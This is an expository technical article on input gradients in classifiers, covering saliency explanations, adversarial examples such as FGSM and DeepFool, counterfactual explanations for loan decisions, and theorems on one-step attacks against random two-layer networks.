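# Gradient-based counterfactual search, adversarial examples and input-gradient explanations

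## The input gradient and its three uses

The input gradient of a classifier is a list of slopes, one for each feature of an input. Each slope is the rate at which the classifier's output changes when that feature changes slightly. Researchers use the same gradient calculation for three purposes. They use it to explain a decision, by identifying the features on which the output depends most steeply. They use it to attack a classifier, by finding a small change to the input that makes the classifier err. They also use it to find a nearby input that would have received a different decision, which an applicant might want to know after a bank has turned her down. These uses developed between 2009 and 2017 in work on drug discovery, image recognition and data protection law.

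### Scores, boundaries and slopes

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, such as an applicant's income and debts or the brightness of every pixel in a picture. With two classes, it outputs a single number, the score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary, and an input that crosses it changes class.

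With more than two classes, a neural network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The score for any pair of classes is the difference between their logits. A final operation, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose a lender's model has two features, yearly income in thousands of pounds and the number of outstanding loans, and computes

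f(x) = 0.1 × income − 0.5 × loans − 3.

An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two loans scores 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, and the lender refuses her. The input gradient is (0.1, −0.5), so another £1,000 of income would raise her score by 0.1, and another loan would lower it by 0.5. She is one point short of the boundary, which she could reach by earning £10,000 more, paying off both loans, or earning £5,000 more and paying off one loan.

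The size of a slope depends on the feature's units. If the lender had recorded income in single pounds, the slope for income would be 0.0001, and income would look trivial beside loans even though the model had not changed. Slopes are comparable only when the features share a scale, so we can compare the slopes of two pixels but not those of income and loan count.

The gradient also depends on which output one differentiates. If a logistic function converts the lender's score into a probability, the applicant at −1 has a 27% chance of approval, and another £1,000 adds about two percentage points. An applicant at −6 has a 0.25% chance, and the same £1,000 adds about one-eightieth as much, although the slope of the score is still 0.1. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) write in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* that counterfactual searches typically use logits, and that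 calculations with logits are often more numerically stable.

The lender's model is linear, so its slopes are the same for every applicant. In a neural network the slopes vary from input to input, so the gradient at one input describes the score only near that input. Multiplying a proposed change by the slopes gives the first-order approximation, which predicts the change in score as if the score followed a straight line.

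### The gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input

Training a network uses a different gradient to set its weights, which are the numbers inside the model, here 0.1 and −0.5, along with the constant −3. During training, an algorithm takes an input with a known answer and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights but not the input. The input gradient measures the effect of changing the input while the weights stay fixed.

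In the lender's model, the slopes of the score with respect to the two weights are the applicant's features, 30 and 2, while the slopes with respect to her features are the weights, 0.1 and −0.5. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working backwards through a network's layers, computes both kinds of gradient, and one pass is enough for one input. Anyone who has the weights and can train the network can therefore compute its input gradient with little computation.

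### The gradient as an explanation

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) gave an early and clear account of the gradient as an explanation. Existing methods mostly ranked features over a whole data set, and only decision trees, they wrote, gave reasons for a single case. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the predicted probability at the input being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the prediction, and the entry's absolute value shows how strongly.

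They wanted this for drug discovery, where chemists repeatedly modify a promising compound and need to know which changes will help. They trained a model on laboratory tests of whether 2,000 compounds cause mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, then computed explanation vectors for another 4,512 compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to promote mutations had predominantly positive slopes, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. The vectors also captured a local exception. Epoxides generally make a compound mutagenic, but in steroids their slope was just below zero, which agrees with a 1983 report by other researchers that steroids are immune to this effect. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation method, because the results could be checked against known chemistry.

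Baehrens and colleagues also used the vector to edit inputs. Starting from a handwritten "two", they took equal steps in the direction of "eight" without recomputing the gradient. Some twos gained the missing strokes and became eights, but some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights. This was already a search for an altered input with a different outcome. Because the classifier gave no probabilities, they took the gradients from an approximation of it, which disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. They also pointed out a limitation of the method. The gradient is zero where the predicted probability peaks, so the explanation there is empty even though the decision depends on the features.

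Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They differentiated the logit of one class with respect to every pixel, took the largest absolute value across the colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map. For visualising a class, they preferred logits to softmax probabilities because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall. They wanted to see what a network had captured and to locate objects without needing boxes drawn around them in the training images. The maps did contain information about where the object was. In a 2013 localisation contest that allowed five guesses per image, boxes derived from the maps gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was not restricted to image labels.

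A saliency map shows where the output is sensitive but, without the signs, doesn't show which way to change a pixel. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that large slopes mark the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which is also a fair description of how to attack a classifier.

### Small changes that fool a network

Also in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network output a chosen incorrect label. They solved this approximately with a standard optimiser, and for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a very similar image that the network misclassified. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to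 1. They called these images adversarial examples, a term now used for any input that someone has altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. With adversarial changes of about 0.06, the network classified none correctly.

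Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption that images very close to a correctly classified one receive the same label, and found that it failed. To see whether the failures were accidents of a particular training run, they trained networks on separate halves of the digit data. A network misclassified between 5% and 8% of the examples built against a network from the other half, compared with 2% to 3% under random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the figures rose to between 22% and 50%. So the weakness is partly shared between networks, though the effect is modest at the original size. They cite Baehrens and colleagues on explaining decisions, but use their own search to look for blind spots.

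The same work tried to remedy this with adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the loss, so that the model learns to resist such changes. This took a lot of computation until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step along the signs of the gradient, called the fast gradient sign method. The size of that step is the budget ε, the most by which the attack may change any one feature. They justified a small budget by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to them.

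### An explanation owed to a person

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) approaches the problem from European data protection law. Its example is a person who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and is told that £45,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that the model classifies as desired, offered to show what would have changed the decision. It should help the recipient understand the decision, contest it if there are grounds, and see what to change next time. The recipient does not have to follow the model's internal logic, and the company does not have to publish it, which matters if the company regards the model as a trade secret.

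Wachter and colleagues searched for such inputs by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the features with an optimiser of the kind used to train networks. In one test, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam (LSAT) scores. One student's explanation was that an LSAT score of 34.0 would have led to an average prediction. For two black students, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as changing their LSAT scores. This is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race, and could be grounds for a complaint. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part.

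In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice has made that claim outdated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a person in her position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor actually applied. Telling her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result "could" be an appropriate way to explain this, but merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court treats something very like a counterfactual as one acceptable form of explanation, without requiring it.

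### One calculation, two names

Wachter and colleagues recognized the overlap with adversarial attacks from the start, calling the smallest change to an image that alters its class "a counterfactual by a different name". But they did not think counterfactuals were reliable for images yet, because an explanation needs an altered input that is possible as well as close to the original, and adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

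Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that the same optimisation problem produces both but argues that they differ. The model's answer on an adversarial example must differ from the true label, a condition that counterfactual explanations don't have to meet. A counterfactual should, however, be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

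His loan example illustrates the difference. An applicant who learns that she would get the loan with €5,000 more salary and one fewer existing loan has something to aim for. If she could also get it by declaring two more pets than she owns, doing so would fool the lender without changing her finances. A similar distinction applies to handwritten digits. Adding the stroke that turns a five into a six changes what the picture shows, but scattering dots around a zero so that the classifier outputs "five" does not.

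The gradient depends only on the model and the input, not on the true label. A steep slope for pets would accurately describe the lender's model, but it would be bad advice for an honest applicant and a useful tip for a dishonest one. If the same calculation yields both an explanation and an attack, what does it reveal about the model?

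## The algebra of one step across the boundary

From an input's score and its gradient, one can predict how far the input lies from the decision boundary and which change would take it there. The prediction rests on the first-order approximation. Let x be the input, g its gradient and δ a proposed change, with one entry per feature. Then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ means multiplying each slope by the change in its feature and adding up the products. For a linear model the two sides are equal. For a neural network the right-hand side is a forecast, and its error depends on the curvature of the score, for which there are proven bounds.

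A step that brings the score to zero must therefore satisfy g·δ = −f(x).

Suppose a lender's model has three features: income, debt and savings, each in units of £10,000. For one applicant the slopes are (2, −1, 2) and the score is −0.9, so the lender refuses her. She needs to add 0.9 to her score to reach the boundary. Paying off £9,000 of debt would do it, and so would £2,250 more income together with £2,250 more savings. The changes in the three features have to satisfy only one equation, so infinitely many steps reach the boundary. To pick the smallest, we first have to decide how to measure the size of a step.

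### Three meanings of "smallest"

The Euclidean length of a step, written ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. A step of a given length therefore changes the score most when it points straight along the gradient (or straight against it, to lower the score). Setting δ to a multiple of g and solving for the multiple gives

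δ = −f(x) g / ‖g‖₂².

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack from this step. For a linear classifier, the step is the perpendicular from the input to the boundary. The applicant's squared slopes add up to 9, so her step is 0.1 × (2, −1, 2) = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), or £2,000 more income, £1,000 less debt and £2,000 more savings.

Now suppose that only the largest change to any single feature counts. Once one feature has moved by some amount ε, moving the others by ε costs nothing extra, so every feature should move by the full ε in whichever direction helps. Each feature then contributes ε times the absolute value of its slope. Together they contribute ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Setting this equal to the missing score gives

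δ = −(f(x) / ‖g‖₁) sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. The applicant's absolute slopes add up to 5, so every feature moves by 0.9/5 = 0.18 and her step is (0.18, −0.18, 0.18). Her debt now moves as far as her income, although its slope is only half as steep.

The third measure is the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of change to a feature can raise the score by the size of that feature's slope, so the smallest total comes from changing only the steepest feature. The applicant needs a change of 0.9/2 = 0.45 units, or £4,500. Income and savings tie for steepest, so she can add the £4,500 to either or split it between them.

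Each step is the smallest by its own measure and larger than necessary by the other two:

| Step | Euclidean length | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (0.18, −0.18, 0.18) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| (0.45, 0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The steps also look different. The third is easy to explain to an applicant because it changes only one feature. In an image, that step would usually be impossible because a pixel can only range from black to white. Once the steepest pixel reached its limit, the next-steepest would have to change too.

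Some attacks work roughly this way. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe one that repeatedly raises the feature whose slopes best combine a steep rise for the class the attacker wants with a steep fall for the other classes taken together. It stops when the class changes or when it has altered a set number of features. The attack is called the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, after the list of slopes it uses to choose each feature, so here a saliency map directs the attack.

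### The estimated distance

In all three cases, the size of the smallest step is the absolute score divided by a measure of the gradient. The divisor is the gradient's Euclidean length if the step is measured by Euclidean distance, the sum of the absolute slopes if it is measured by the largest change to any feature, and the steepest slope if it is measured by the total change. For the applicant, the estimates are 0.3, 0.18 and 0.45 respectively.

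Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, prove this for the family of p-norms. The p-norm of a step raises each absolute entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Total change is the case p = 1, Euclidean length is p = 2, and the largest change is the limit as p grows. If the step is measured with the p-norm, the gradient must be measured with the dual norm, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. This is because a step in any given direction must be as long as the missing score divided by the score gained per unit of movement in that direction. The shortest step therefore takes the direction with the largest gain per unit, and that gain is, by definition, the dual norm of the gradient.

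For a linear classifier, this estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is exact. The exact distance is intractable for a deep network, so Elsayed and colleagues built the estimate into the training loss to push the boundary away from the training examples.

Without the gradient, a raw score is a poor guide to how close a decision was. An applicant with a score of −9 and slopes of (20, −10, 20) is exactly as far from the boundary as the applicant with −0.9. Multiplying a model's score by a positive constant changes no decisions. It scales the score and the gradient equally, so the constant cancels when the score is divided by the gradient's length to give the distance.

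There is some evidence that the estimate holds over short distances. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) used it to measure the gap between the decision boundaries of two classifiers. It then followed the score along the gradient from 200 test inputs that lay between the two boundaries. The estimate was typically accurate for a network with 938 parameters and became more accurate as the networks grew to 6.4 million parameters. However, the inputs had only ten features, and the two boundaries were already close together.

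### Repeating the step

If the score curves, a single step may stop short of the boundary or overshoot it. Suppose extra income helps the applicant less and less, so raising it by t units gives a score of −0.9 + 2t − t². The slope at the start is still 2, and the predicted step is still 0.45. After that step her score is −0.20, so the lender still refuses her.

DeepFool, the attack built on the Euclidean step, deals with this by recomputing the gradient at the new point and stepping again. The slope at the applicant's new point is 1.1, and the second step adds 0.18 units to her income and brings the score to −0.034. A third step adds 0.046 and brings it to −0.002. Her income has then risen by 0.680 units in total. The true crossing is at 0.684 units, or about £6,840, compared with the first step's estimate of £4,500.

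In this example the steps keep getting closer to the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this often happens in practice, so they multiply the final change by 1.02. Here that gives 0.694 and a score just above zero.

In proving a theorem, *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows that the true distance to the boundary in a chosen direction is the missing score plus the error of the straight-line prediction (predicted minus actual score at the crossing), all divided by the initial slope. In the income example, the prediction leaves out the term −t², which is −0.468 at the crossing, so the true step is (0.9 + 0.468)/2 = 0.684. The error arises because the gradient gives the correct slope at the starting point but not how the slope changes along the way.

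With many classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the predicted class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the length of the difference between the logits' gradients, then steps towards the boundary it estimates is nearest. This may not be the boundary with the runner-up. If the runner-up's logit is 1 below the predicted class's and the gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away. If another rival's logit is 3 below but its gradient difference has length 10, its boundary is only about 0.3 away, so DeepFool steps towards that one.

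Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function equals zero by repeatedly following its tangent. They also point out that it is greedy. Each step takes what appears from the current point to be the shortest route to the boundary, but the steps together may not form the shortest route from the original input. A DeepFool result that changes the class is therefore an upper limit on the true distance. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses such results as estimates of the distance and tracks their average during training, in both the Euclidean and the largest-change measure. Those averages are too high if the search tends to miss the shortest route.

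### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

An applicant wants a certain outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. An attacker can also start with a fixed budget and look for the change that does the most damage. Goodfellow and colleagues took this second approach. They replaced the loss J with its own first-order approximation and asked which change raises it most if no feature may move by more than ε. By the same reasoning as before, every feature should move by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

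δ = ε sign(∇J).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, a step of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Solving this rule for ε gives the distance estimate.

It remains to connect the loss to the score. With two classes, let p be the probability of approval that the logistic function computes from the score, and let the label t be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is "approve" and −log(1 − p) when it is "refuse". Differentiating either one gives

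∇J = (p − t) g.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) derives this for a linear model, and the chain rule extends it to any score that has a gradient. Since p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor p − t is positive for the label "refuse" and negative for "approve". The loss gradient therefore points in the same direction as the score gradient for "refuse" and in the opposite direction for "approve", and otherwise differs from it only in length.

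The applicant's score of −0.9 corresponds to p = 0.29. With the label "refuse", the loss gradient is 0.29 × (2, −1, 2), whose signs (+, −, +) match those of the step (0.18, −0.18, 0.18). FGSM therefore moves in the same direction as the smallest step under the largest-change measure. The smallest step changes each input by 0.18, just enough to reach the boundary, whereas FGSM changes each by a budget ε that the attacker chooses. With ε = 0.1 the predicted score is −0.4 and the applicant is still refused. With ε = 0.25 it is +0.35 and the decision changes.

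The direction reverses if the label is "approve", for instance because the applicant would have repaid the loan and the model is wrong about her. Raising the loss with FGSM then lowers her score further. So raising the loss leads towards the boundary only if the label matches the model's current prediction. To reach a chosen class, one lowers the loss for that class instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives FGSM in this form, with a minus sign. With two classes, lowering the loss for "approve" and raising the loss for "refuse" produce the same step.

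Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for a linear model with two classes, meaning that no other change within the limit ε moves the score further toward the other class. The decision stays the same under every such change exactly when the absolute score is greater than ε‖g‖₁. They hypothesized that FGSM should also work against deep networks, because many network components behave almost linearly to make training easier. FGSM caused high error rates on the networks they tested.

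Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change. The formula also varies between papers. Papernot and colleagues print it without the sign function, so the step follows the gradient itself, which is the Euclidean direction.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the loss gradient may no longer point towards any single boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as a sum of logit gradients weighted by the softmax probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can rearrange their formula as

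∇J = Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y),

where z_y is the logit of the labelled class, and the sum runs over every other class i, with logit zᵢ and probability pᵢ. Each term is the gradient of a logit difference and raises one rival relative to the labelled class. The loss gradient mixes them, giving the most weight to the most probable rivals.

Following the mixture can require a larger step than aiming at one rival. Suppose a network takes an image with two features and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.2 to "fox". Let the gradient of the dog–cat logit difference be (3, −1) and that of the fox–cat difference be (−1, 3). The loss gradient is 0.2 × (3, −1) + 0.2 × (−1, 3) = (0.4, 0.4), so FGSM raises both features. Each rival then gains on "cat" at a rate of 2 per unit of ε. Raising the first feature and lowering the second would close the gap between "dog" and "cat" at a rate of 4.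 That gap is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10, so the step toward "dog" crosses the boundary at ε = 0.27, while FGSM crosses at ε = 0.55. DeepFool avoids this problem because it aims each step at a single rival.

### Confident predictions

The loss gradient also shrinks when the network assigns high probability to the labelled class. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of the negative log-odds, log((1 − p)/p), multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. The paper derives this for gradients with respect to a language model's weights, but the derivation starts from the logits, and the same steps apply to input gradients. At p = 0.99, the loss gradient is 1% as long as the log-odds gradient.

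Multiplying the loss gradient by a positive number doesn't change the signs of its components, so in theory FGSM takes the same step whether the gradient is large or tiny. A search that moves in proportion to the gradient would hardly move when the gradient is tiny.

The size of the gradient depends on which label the loss refers to. For the earlier applicant, with a score of −6 and a 0.25% chance of approval, the loss for "refuse" has a gradient of 0.0025g, while the loss for "approve" has a gradient of −0.9975g, almost the full length of g. For networks with many classes, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds that when the network confidently picks one class, that class's probability dominates the sum in the gradient of the loss for any other class. This leaves the difference between two logit gradients. A counterfactual search that lowers the loss for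 the desired class therefore avoids the shrinkage that an attacker meets when raising the loss for the current one.

A computer rounds a small enough gradient entry to exactly zero. Its sign is then zero too, so FGSM doesn't change the corresponding input value. Croce and Hein showed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and even an attack with 100 steps was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made the attack work far better, so the network had looked robust because of the scale of its logits.

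This can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in models trained on images of ballots, with no defence in place. Differentiating the difference between the two logits, instead of the loss, fixed the problem. That difference is the score, and its gradient has no factor that vanishes as the model grows confident. The same choice matters for explanations, because a blank map of loss gradients may only mean that the model was very confident.

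### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign step to explain how changes too small to see can alter a decision. If a linear model has n features and the average absolute slope is m, the step changes the score by εmn. The limit ε applies to each feature separately, so extra features add to the change in score without any single feature having to change more.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute slope is 0.01 and the budget is 1/255, a single 8-bit step. Each value then shifts the score by only about 0.00004 on average, but together they shift it by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. With two classes, that is enough to lower a prediction's confidence from 99.7% to 50%.

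Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random and all the slopes have size 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 0.015. The aligned step has an effect 388 times this standard deviation, although no pixel moves any further. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw on handwritten digits, where heavy random noise did less harm than a slight adversarial change. Goodfellow and colleagues expected little from training on random noise as a defence, because such noise is on average unrelated to any given direction.

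The arithmetic is sound, but two later papers dispute the claim that a model's vulnerability grows in proportion to its number of features. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that m, the average slope, does not stay fixed as n grows. Networks normally start training with smaller weights where a neuron has more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. The average slope then falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect of the sign step grows with √n rather than n. They proved this for a broad class of untrained networks and tested it on trained ones by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256, copying neighbouring pixels. Vulnerability grew with √n in these tests, though adversarial training weakened the growth and, when strong enough, removed it.

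Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that as the number of features grows, the score itself may grow as fast as the change to it. They trained one linear classifier to tell threes from sevens in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier with about fifty times as many features was no easier to fool.

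The distance estimate is consistent with both results because it is a ratio. More features can raise ‖g‖₁, but the distance shrinks only if |f(x)| does not rise in proportion, and that depends on how the model was trained. Tanay and Griffin give an artificial example with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns weights near zero for the left half and near one for the right. For a black image, |f(x)| is then about 2,500 and ‖g‖₁ is about 5,000, so the 5,000 pixels in the right half each have to move by 0.5 to reach the boundary. That change turns the right half visibly grey, so no imperceptible change fools the model, even though it is linear and has 10,000 features.

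Tiny changes to many features can add up, but the total may not be enough to cross the boundary. Linearity also does not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites examples that violate the classifier's local linearity, and notes that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

### What depends on the units

Because slopes depend on the features' units, so does the smallest step. Suppose the lender records debt in units of £100,000 instead of £10,000 and adjusts the model so that every decision stays the same. The applicant's slopes become (2, −10, 2), and debt, previously the least steep feature, is now the steepest. All three "smallest" steps change:

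| Measure | Debt in units of £10,000 | Debt in units of £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | income +£2,000, debt −£1,000, savings +£2,000 | income +£167, debt −£8,333, savings +£167 |
| Largest change | income +£1,800, debt −£1,800, savings +£1,800 | income +£643, debt −£6,429, savings +£643 |
| Total change | income or savings +£4,500 | debt −£9,000 |

The advice has changed from earning more to paying off debt, although the applicant and the model's behaviour are the same. Of the two steps that move every feature, the Euclidean step is more sensitive to the choice of units. Making the unit of debt ten times larger multiplies the ratio of debt repayment to income rise by 100 under the Euclidean measure and by 10 under the largest-change measure.

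Changing the units does not change the forecast for any particular proposal. Another £4,500 of income brings the applicant to the boundary in either version, because the slope and the number of units change inversely, leaving their product the same. The claim "£1,000 more income adds 0.2 to the score" therefore depends only on the model, while "income matters most" and "this is the nearest approved applicant" also depend on the choice of units.

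Image classifiers avoid the worst of this problem because pixels share a unit, but the budget ε still can't be interpreted without its scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with ε = 0.007, which is the size of one 8-bit step after pixel values are converted for that network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 0.0039. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the strength of their adversarial training in normalised units, which must be multiplied by 0.2 for comparison with the 0-to-1 scale that Carlini and Wagner use.

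*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies the distance estimate to the values that hidden layers output. In networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, a layer's values can be rescaled without changing any of the network's classifications, but every estimated distance in that layer changes. The paper therefore divides the distances by the overall spread of the layer's values before comparing networks.

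A shared unit does not determine which measure to use, either. Tanay and Griffin call the largest-change measure "reasonable but arbitrary" for images, since it assigns the same size to changing one corner pixel by ε as to changing every pixel by ε. The choice is even harder for the applicant, because earning another £1,000 a year and paying off £1,000 of debt may take very different amounts of effort, and her bank's model contains no information about that effort.

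## Theorems on how far the linear prediction holds

The first-order approximation is exact for a linear score. For any other score, its error depends on how much the gradient changes along the step, and Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove a bound on that error. Suppose we want to change the score by η. The Euclidean step that should do this is δ = ηg/‖g‖₂², where g is the gradient at the starting input x. Their Lemma 1 is the inequality

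|f(x + δ) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η| · max ‖∇f(x + v) − g‖₂ / ‖g‖₂,

where the maximum runs over every displacement v no longer than δ. In words, the prediction errs by at most the intended change times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length.

At the start of the step, the score changes at a rate that would produce exactly η by the end. Further along, the rate differs from this by at most |η| times the relative change in the gradient, and adding up these differences over the step proves the bound. So if the gradient changes by no more than 20% within the step's length, the step produces between 80% and 120% of the intended change.

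For the applicant whose score is −0.9 + 2t − t² after t extra units of income, the linear prediction was that the first step of 0.45 units would add 0.9 to her score. The slope falls 45% over that step, from 2 to 1.1, so the bound on the error is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The actual shortfall is 0.2025, half the bound, because the slope falls steadily over the step, while the bound is calculated as if the full 45% drop applied throughout.

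The bound is useful for proving that one step changes the class for a whole family of networks. It isn't needed for a single input, because running the model on the altered input shows whether the class has changed.

### Random two-layer networks

Bubeck and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer and random weights. The input has d features and length √d, so a typical feature has size 1. Each of the k hidden units takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a fixed function ψ, called the activation function. The score is

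f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x),

where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, which gives the vector a length of about 1.

A sum of k terms of size 1 with random signs is typically about √k, so after division by √k the score is of order 1. The gradient is a similar sum of k vectors, and its length is also of order 1. The estimated distance to the boundary is therefore of order 1, while the input has length √d. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of the input's length.

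The prediction is reliable at this distance because the curvature is small. In any given direction, the contributions of the hidden units mostly cancel, leaving a curvature of about 1/d. Even in the worst direction, the curvature is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by roughly 1/√d of its length, and by Lemma 1 the prediction error is just as small. The gradient changes substantially only over distances of about √d.

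The theorem guarantees that, for any fixed input and with high probability over the random weights, a single gradient step of order 1 flips the sign of the score. The proof deliberately uses a step longer than needed, one that would change the score by at least ten times its current size if the linear prediction were exact. The gradient changes by at most a tenth, so the score still crosses zero by a wide margin.

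With a smooth activation function, the width k can be almost exponential in d. The conditions are stricter for ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With ReLUs, k must be at least a constant times d log² d and well below exp(d^0.24).

ReLUs are harder to analyse because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 when their input passes zero. The network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the curvature is undefined at the jump. Bubeck and colleagues therefore distinguish three scales:

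- At the macroscopic scale, where steps are comparable to √d, the score may vary in a complicated way.
- At the mesoscopic scale, where steps are much shorter than √d, the score is almost linear.
- At the microscopic scale, where steps are much shorter than 1, the gradient of a ReLU network is not smooth, and the proof has to count how many units can switch.

For a fixed step of length R, they show that each unit switches with probability at most R√(2 log d / d) + 1/d. With R = 1 and d = 150,528 features, the bound is about 1.3%. The units that switch have random signs, so their effects on the gradient partly cancel.

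But the gradient step depends on the weights, so the proof has to cover every possible step, including tiny variations that switch unusually many units. It shows that such a variation can switch at most 4d units, which together change the gradient by about √(d/k), ignoring logarithms. This change is negligible only if the network is much wider than the input, which is why k has a lower limit.

Bubeck and colleagues also tested untrained networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 sets of random weights and 100 inputs for each. They searched along the gradient for the smallest multiple η∇f(x), with |η| below 20, that changed the sign of f. With one hidden layer, they found such a multiple for every input once d and k were above 50. Deeper networks needed larger d and k to reach 100%.

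The limit of 20 was the same in every dimension, and at d = 50 it could allow a step longer than the input. The average smallest η is stronger evidence, because it stayed roughly constant as d grew while the inputs' length grew as √d. The search tried many step lengths, so it shows that a boundary lies along the gradient but doesn't show that the first-order formula gives its exact distance.

### Other architectures

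In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Schacham studied random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with high probability. They conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary, and Bubeck and colleagues partly settled this conjecture.

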